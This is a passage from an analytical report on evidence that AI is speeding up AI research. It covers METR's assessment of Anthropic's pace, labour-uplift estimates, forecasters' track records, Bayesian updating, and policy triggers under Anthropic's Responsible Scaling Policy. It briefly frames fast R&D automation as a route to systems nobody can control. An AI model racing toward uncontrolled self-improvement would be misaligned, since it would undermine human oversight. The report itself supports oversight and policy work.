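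Later results could show whether AI labour is the main cause. If it is, OpenAI should see a second acceleration, because its researchers also use agents throughout the day. Anthropic's pace should also keep rising as its models improve, unless research gets harder just as fast. If both companies stayed at about twice their original pace through 2027 while agents took over much more of the work, nostalgebraist's explanation would be considerably more plausible.

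Other errors could exaggerate the change or hide it. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so differences between its strongest models are hard to measure. dprkay suggests that an index may tend towards a straight line because developers keep designing new benchmarks around what current models can do.

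### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates an approximately tenfold labour uplift. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

A company can improve its models by training on more chips or by finding what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, software improvements that get the same result from less computing power. Suppose that in a normal year the index rises by 14 points, nine from software and five from additional chips. Doubling that rise to 28 points while chips still contribute five would require 23 points from software, about 2.6 times as much as before. In general, if software accounts for a share *f* of normal progress, doubling total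 progress requires software progress to speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/*f*. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60% to 80%, which gives factors between about 2.3 and 2.7. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because it is unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to *L*ʷ × *K*¹⁻ʷ, where *L* is researchers' labour, *K* is computing power for experiments, and *w* is the weight of labour. If labour and computing power matter equally (*w* = ½), doubling the rate with no extra computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Redwood Research estimates that doubling the pace requires a fivefold acceleration of staff's work, which is close to the fourfold figure here.

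The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each month at the new pace requires more labour than the month before. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. Human staff cannot grow fast enough to sustain a doubled pace, so AI's contribution has to keep rising. Cotra concludes that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is perhaps tenfold, though substantially higher or lower values are also plausible.

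The weight of labour makes a large difference to this result. The table shows the uplift needed before any allowance for harder ideas.

| Weight of labour (*w*) | Software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 4 | 5.2 |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| One third | 8 | 16 | 27 |

If experiments depend mostly on chips, as in the bottom row, researchers would have to work far faster than even Anthropic's staff say they do. So either labour matters more than that row assumes, or AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes.

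The starting figure matters just as much. When METR included all developers, it found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. At that speed, the same example with nine points from software and five from chips gives a labour uplift of about 2.6, not far above the minimum of two that Kwa inferred from the amount of code Anthropic's staff write. Cotra supports the higher number with informal polls in which staff reported an average uplift of about twelve, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

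Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would speed up the work less, because large teams waste a lot of effort on coordination. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift would be possible only if AI greatly sped up more than 90% of the work. If people still make the important research decisions at their normal speed, those decisions must take up less than a tenth of their time, or the extra experiments must be making up for slow or mediocre choices. The researcher who told METR about trying far more ideas was describing the second possibility. This is some evidence that a company can get a large acceleration while research judgement remains mostly human.

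The doubling also bears on whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

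Davidson also points out that a doubling of progress would still be some reason for concern if AI had contributed little extra labour. If hiring and experiment compute hadn't grown faster either, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than before. A given amount of automated labour would therefore produce more progress once companies had it.

### Internal models and the public record

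A company can use a model in its research long before releasing it, and may never release it. Outsiders who plot only released models therefore see the trend late.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic made one large step with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The scores of newer internal models made that account much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier document on one of Anthropic's models. But nostalgebraist also sees the late-2025 change in the public index, so the internal scores are probably most useful for showing that the faster pace continued.

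A constant delay would not hide acceleration for long. If Anthropic always released models three months after its staff started using them, the public trend would have the same slope as the internal one, three months later. A changing delay would distort the public slope. Suppose internal models improve by 28 points a year, twice the old pace, while the delay grows from two months to four. The public would see only ten months' worth of progress that year, or about 23 points, so the pace would appear to have risen 1.7-fold rather than doubling. If the true pace stayed at 14 points a year and the delay shrank from four months to two, the pace would appear to have risen about 1.2-fold.

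A company therefore has some control over how fast its progress seems, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. It might hold back a model because of a security risk, or hurry one out because a competitor has released something better. Dating each model by when most staff could use it, as METR did, avoids this problem.

The index also does not measure how intensively a company uses its models. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users can. A company with enough chips can have many agents try a hard problem and keep the best result. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore get very different amounts of research from them.

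### What a delay costs

Old evidence becomes misleading faster as progress speeds up. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, results that are *m* months old understate the best current horizon by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). The table compares this with the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in 2025.

| Age of the evidence | Underestimate if horizons double every 3.6 months | Underestimate if they double every 7 months |
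|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

A reader who learns of a 27-hour horizon three months after the tests should therefore expect the best models to have reached about 48 hours. After six months, the figure would be about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks. Learning of the result after three months instead of six would nearly halve the error.

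Even quick evaluations involve some delay. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, from tests and information that Anthropic provided before the release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. These findings became public on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. At the November growth rate, horizons would have lengthened by about a third in that time. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report concerned models from 15 July and came out almost four months later, long enough for horizons to double.

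The delays before publication are longer. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in models. If the pace of research doubled in January, the index might not start rising faster until between April and July. In the example above, the change would then take about five more months to stand out from the scatter. With another six weeks for writing, review and publication, the public would find out between mid-October and the following January. By then, time horizons would have grown six- to elevenfold even if their growth had not sped up.

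Better statistics could shorten only part of this wait. Companies can measure a new training method in small trials before they use it in a large model, so estimates of algorithmic progress should change months before a capability index does. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR recommended that the company report more leading indicators like these. By October, METR had seen estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but they were among the evidence it could not publish.

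## How well have forecasters read the signs, and how should they reason now?

Evidence about AI research reaches the public months late, so anyone planning ahead has to rely partly on forecasts. Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on measurable tasks, though a few have overestimated it. Nearly all the forecasts that have come due concern coding, mathematics or revenue, so they are much weaker evidence about how well anyone can predict the automation of research judgement.

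### The record since 2024

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, Todd himself and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Who made the forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
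| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

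Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Most of the misses in the table probably occurred because the fast trend unexpectedly continued, so they are closer to one large error than to five separate ones.

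Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

In January 2026 Cotra published a forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth seemed to have sped up. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours. By 5 March Cotra considered 24 hours much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

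The original forecast now looks better than it did in March, because in November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The comparison is loose, because METR had switched to harder tasks by then and Cotra's second guess was about tasks like the old ones. Still, METR's 12-hour estimate was a single, very imprecise measurement. It was a reason to raise the forecast, but perhaps not fourfold.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that this had not happened. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt then expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but several models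 in a row exceeded that expectation. In spring 2026, writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised the probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called these guesses unstable. Most of the evidence behind the change was about engineering rather than judgement.

AI 2027 also overestimated the pace of progress at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

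One forecast of a slowdown has done badly so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning, and that they could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power. It predicted that time horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, though the forecast could yet prove right in 2027.

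Forecasters have done better on technology than on politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews an old essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's best-known forecaster, and finds that its predictions about chatbots and agents held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. The weaker record on politics matters for predicting when AI research will be automated, because most forecasts assume that companies and governments will not deliberately slow it down.

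No one has a track record of forecasting the date of full automation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities are reliable.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

In 2018, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2070, and by November 2020 it was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project postponed its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because it had come to expect AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company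 would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

By August the group had a simple way to estimate that date from uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* now and the gain doubles every *T* months, the time until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder, *U\**, is

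*T* × log₂((*U\** − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of twofold, a gain that doubles every five months, and a 20-fold uplift for an Automated Coder. The gain is the uplift minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the result for other inputs.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Months until 20-fold uplift | Date |
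|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |

The figure of 1.2 comes from the high end of METR's disrupted developer trial, and four comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The forecast therefore shifts by over a year and a half depending on how useful AI is assumed to be today.

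The group's overall forecasts were just as spread out. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The AI 2027 scenario had placed it in about April 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

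The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's estimated research judgement, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
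| Self-reported uplift | How much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each extra ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that progress won't accelerate further. It extends the recent rate until AI's judgement reaches the level the group requires for SAR. The method gives a date of July when the inputs are fixed at or near their central values, and allowing for uncertainty in them shifts that date by two months.

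Each index point of capability now seems to add more uplift than before, and the method based on index points extrapolates this trend. For example, if ten points once raised uplift from 1.2 to 1.5, a factor of 1.25, and the next ten raised it from 1.5 to 3, a factor of two, the method projects further growth in that factor. The resulting forecast is December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago.

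For the filtered model, the group ran its existing simulation with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of those runs reach SAR by February 2027. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because acceleration built up more gradually in the runs that met both conditions than in most of those that met only the first.

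Filtering makes sense if the simulation is right and only its inputs were wrong. But even in the aggressive version, fewer than one run in 25 was that fast, which is a reason to doubt the simulation too. Lifland and colleagues looked for their mistakes and reached no strong conclusion.

In the filtered model's median run, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher in September 2026, a result evaluators could check now. Public evidence suggests otherwise, since even the best model in TASTE chose between research proposals less well than researchers do. Anthropic's internal models may be better. If they aren't, the simulation probably attributes to judgement a speed-up that came from faster execution, and SAR is further off than February.

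Everyone who wrote the post concluded that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

### Surveys that ask about other milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that its expert panel's median forecast was 2050 for when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. On a different question, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that Anthropic surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults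 in August.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | Full AI R&D automation | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting panel: experts | Outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050; 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting panel: superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
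| Anthropic staff | Capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| American adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

SAR could arrive in 2027 even if the panel's milestone doesn't arrive until 2050. AI research is one occupation, with plenty of digital data and heavy investment in automating it, while a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years. Differences in definition can shift forecast dates by even more. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same definitions and data still disagree widely.

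One of the panel's nearer forecasts allows a fairer comparison. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Todd predicted that AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right and task length keeps growing at METR's latest rate, AI will reach eight hours by about mid-February 2027. The experts will then have been about three years too late, which would be some reason to move their other dates earlier. It would not justify moving 2050 to 2027, because many occupations depend on skills the software tasks don't test.

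The staff survey's result is less extreme than its headline suggests. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of the work they do now, but someone could believe that and still expect people to make most research decisions that year. In that sense, the typical employee in August may have been more cautious than the AI Futures Project was in November.

### What sceptics dispute

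Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then changed position. Tadepalli's first objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is to the step from SAR to superintelligence. Even a perfect AI researcher might need data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms to match the experts who work there, and faster research at Anthropic is no evidence about how long that takes. Cotra, by contrast, argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

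Tadepalli's other objections concern SAR itself. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in AI uplift. If the effects multiply, everything else would account for a factor of about 1.5 in METR's 1.9. Some of the extra chips would still be an indirect effect of AI, but a company cannot keep doubling the growth rate of its chip supply, so the forecast would change.

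Tadepalli's strongest point concerns staff reports. The same model implies that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI systems. Few researchers would agree to that trade. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, rather than seven or twelve.

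However, OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their total uplift compared with no AI must be higher than they reported. It would need to be several times higher to match what Anthropic's staff reported.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks in autumn 2026 even though outsiders had assumed its internal models were weaker. Catching up should have been difficult if better internal models were now the main source of progress. This is modest evidence that they are not, since Google may have had good internal models that outsiders didn't know about.

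*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a position between the two. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thinks many people reacted so strongly to METR's findings because they had ignored similar statements from the companies for months.

### How much a zero should change a forecast

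Suppose someone gives equal odds to AI research automation being "near" or "far". A new model then scores zero on a hard test of whole research projects. A zero has a probability of 0.7 if automation is near, because even a strong system can fail every task in a small test, and 0.95 if it is far. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of "near" is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.35 / 0.825 = 42%

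The score of zero lowers the probability that automation is near only from 50% to 42%. A score above zero would have raised it to 86% (0.15/0.175), because such a score is six times as likely if automation is near than if it is not. For a zero to lower the probability to 10%, the test would have to be sensitive enough that a system close to automating research scored zero only about one time in ten.

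Forecasters often go wrong by asking only whether a result fits their view. A score of zero is very likely if automation is far off, but almost as likely if it is near. Before a test, forecasters should write down how likely each result would be in both cases. If a result is about equally likely in both, they will learn little from it, however hard the test is.

The same arithmetic applies when a model gave a low probability to what happened. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the AI Futures Project's August simulation, which gave at most a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up, and thought the chance would be 30% if the simulation was badly wrong. Accepting the 1.7 figure should cut that confidence to about 35%, so most of the forecast should then come from other methods.

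### Signals that share a source

If five independent signals each double the odds that automation is near, even odds become 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But signals that share a source provide less evidence. When *n* equally strong signals agree and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Five signals with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent signals, which raise even odds to 2.5 to 1, or 71%.

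Much of the evidence for SAR in 2027 comes from one company. Anthropic supplied the capability index, the staff polls, the automation levels and the documents behind METR's 80% guess. The 1.7 figure also depends heavily on redacted evidence, as 凤凰网 notes. Because the extrapolations rely so much on one source, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The same caution applies to the August forecasts. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but all three dates relied on the same simulation.

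In practice nobody knows how correlated the signals are. A forecaster can instead count the best signal in full, then ask how much each further signal adds once the earlier ones are known. Reports of a 12-fold uplift might be three times as likely if automation is near as if it is not. But once the forecaster knows from the index that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast, staff are likely to be enthusiastic in either case, and the ratio might fall to 1.2. If the forecaster started at even odds and the index doubled them, the two signals together would give a probability of 71%, compared with 86% if the reports were still counted at the full ratio of three.

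Forecasters should look for pieces of evidence that could each be wrong for a different reason. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect signals. A blind test of research judgement, a trade-off survey at OpenAI and data on the pace of progress at Google DeepMind would be more informative than extending Anthropic's figures in a sixth way.

### From a saturated test to real work

To forecast when AI will automate real work, forecasters need to add a lag to the date they expect it to saturate a benchmark. If AI handles tasks *g* times longer on the benchmark than at work, and the task length it can handle doubles every *D* months in both settings, the lag is *D* × log₂(*g*). Redwood Research put the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company tasks at two to three times, which gives a lag of four to six months with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam's 33-fold gap would mean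 a lag of 18 months, or almost three years if the task length AI can handle at work doubles only every seven months.

Past cases show that the lag between benchmark success and new research depends heavily on how easily results can be checked. In September 2026, AI saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 and OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new mathematics, and had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. In AI research, models had nearly saturated Anthropic's paper-reproduction test by around the end of 2025, but people at OpenAI were still setting research priorities in September 2026.

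For engineering and other verifiable tasks, forecasters should therefore expect short lags. Long projects may not add much delay either. Cotra suggests that once agents reliably handle 80-hour tasks, some could manage others and make progress on projects of any size, but doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

Adding a lag to a coding benchmark's saturation date gives only a guess about research judgement, because the benchmark does not measure the ability to choose a problem. It is better to forecast the automation of coding and judgement separately and take the later date for SAR. If coding looks likely to be automated by late 2027 and judgement by 2030, the forecast for SAR should be 2030, and the forecast for large speed-ups should be earlier.

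### People who know more but may be biased

Employees of AI companies see internal models months before anyone else, but they also chose to work there, often own shares, and spend their days with others who expect rapid progress, all of which could bias their forecasts. Outside groups have a milder version of this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, seem unusually interested in AI.

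Forecasters should consider what insiders say without taking their dates at face value. Suppose an employee has a 90% chance of saying that automation is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who starts at 50% should move only to 60% if the employee says automation is near, but should drop to 20% if the employee says it is far off. Statements that run against an insider's interests or reputation deserve more weight.

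Changes in what insiders report are often more reliable than the levels themselves. Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported coding uplift rising from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months. If staff always reported twice the true gain above 1, true uplift rose only from 1.125 to 2.5, but the gain still grew twelvefold. The reports would overstate that growth if the exaggeration also grew, which is plausible when colleagues are excited about a new model.

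Better questions can reduce the bias. Staff who readily say that AI makes them 12 times as fast find it harder to say they would give up nine-tenths of their chips to keep using it. Asking about such trades at several companies, with the same wording, would be far more useful than another poll on how many times faster AI makes people. Forecasts whose outcomes are already known also help. By Todd's rule, when a company leader promises something in six months, outsiders should expect it in six to 18 months.

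### What would separate the views by late 2027

The AI Futures Project and its critics agree about most of what has happened so far, but they should expect different things over the next six to twelve months. The thresholds below are rough, though each is specific enough to show whether a forecast was wrong.

| What to check | When | If SAR is coming in 2027 | If AI has contributed less than METR guessed |
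|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, relative to its pace before October 2025 | June 2027 | Above 2.5 times and rising | At or below 2 times |
| Computing power that the median researcher would give up to keep AI, compared with having none | June 2027 | Most of the team's share | Less than half |
| New pairs of research proposals, judged by internal models | June 2027 | As good as another researcher | Still clearly worse |
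| Decisions about which experiments to run | December 2027 | Staff adopt most of AI's choices, which do at least as well as their own | Staff still make nearly all of them |

The proposal test is the most urgent, because internal models should already do well on it if the filtered model is right. The pace of progress is easier for outsiders to follow, and if AI labour is speeding it up, the acceleration should appear at several companies. Scores on benchmarks of work unlike AI research, such as the Remote Labor Index, would test Tadepalli's separate claim that superintelligence does not follow quickly from SAR.

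Forecasters should assign probabilities to these results before they arrive. For example, a forecaster might think a pace above 2.5 times by June has a 60% chance if SAR is coming in 2027 and a 15% chance otherwise. If they started out thinking SAR in 2027 was 50% likely, seeing that pace would raise their estimate to 80%, and not seeing it would lower their estimate to 32%.

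## What should policymakers and companies do before the signs are clear?

A government that restricts AI research too early may give up medical and economic benefits for nothing, but if it waits for proof, companies may already have built systems that nobody can control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by 30 countries, calls this an evidence dilemma. It is especially hard to resolve for AI R&D automation because the evidence comes late and companies hold most of it. But governments have many options between a full restriction and doing nothing. Some impose so little burden that they are worthwhile even if automation is far off, and they would make it safer to delay the more burdensome ones.

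### When acting early is worth the cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the danger is real. It is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, a government should act at any probability above 2%.

Nobody can reliably quantify a loss such as humanity losing control of AI. The rule is still useful because it shows that cheap measures don't require a confident forecast. It also helps explain why, as Sarma and colleagues point out, two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose different policies.

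However, the rule omits the option of waiting for a warning before acting. If the warning comes in time with probability *q*, the expected cost of waiting is *p*(*qC* + (1−*q*)*L*). The table uses the same costs and assumes a 10% probability of danger.

| Chance that the warning comes in time | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $2.6 billion | $1 billion |
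| 80% | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
| 90% | $0.6 billion | $1 billion |

Waiting is better than acting now only if the warning has more than about an 82% chance of coming in time. If the chance is 50%, the government should act now and pay $1 billion. Measurements that raised the chance to 90% would let it wait at an expected cost of $600 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $400 million for them.

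### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger has to come early enough to leave at least the time needed to detect the change, decide on a response and carry it out before the danger arrives. If the pace of AI progress doubled, the public would probably learn of it about ten months to a year after research sped up. The table compares a government that relies on public evidence with one that receives monthly reports from companies and has already agreed on a plan. The times for deciding on a response and carrying it out are guesses.

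| Step | Public evidence, no plan | Monthly reports, plan ready |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 months | 1 month |
| Decide | 3 months | 1 month |
| Carry out | 4 months | 2 months |
| Total | 17 months | 4 months |
| Growth in time horizons meanwhile, doubling every 3.6 months | 26 times | 2.2 times |

Suppose the danger begins when models can do tasks that take a skilled person 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. The government without a plan would have to start responding when time horizons reached 38 hours, while the one with a plan could wait until about 460 hours. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so at the current growth rate the first government would have less than two months left and the second would have about 15 months.

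If time horizons grew twice as fast, the first government would have needed to set its trigger at about 1.4 hours, which models passed in 2025. Nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous, and horizons are weak evidence about research judgement. But the example shows that a government can gain more than a year by preparing, even if its forecasts don't improve.

### Anthropic's two tests

Several AI companies have set warning thresholds, levels of capability or speed at which they have said they will act. The most detailed threshold for AI R&D is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold.

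The first test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

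The policy defines doubling as making two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a doubled year's would be equivalent to having 81 times as much (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet that definition.

The two tests cover different risks. The replacement test depends heavily on research judgement, because AI that ran experiments extremely well but chose them badly could not replace Anthropic's researchers. Such AI could still double the company's pace, so the acceleration test can give a warning even if people make the important choices.

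The word "expect" also matters because it lets Anthropic respond earlier. By the time a doubling is observed, the faster research has already happened. But if Anthropic acts on an expected doubling, outsiders need to see its forecasts to check the decision.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic was using on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though they posed little risk of catastrophe. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

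A company can therefore reach a warning threshold well before its models are dangerous, as intended. But METR's estimate of 1.97 is so close to the limit of 2 that small choices about the data could determine whether the company had to act.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned in its first filing to sell shares to the public that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acknowledged that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment a few days later and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

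On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both can be true, because the assessment covered a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

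Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A government waiting for a clear public signal could easily have missed this one, which appeared in an amended share prospectus.

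### What happens at the threshold

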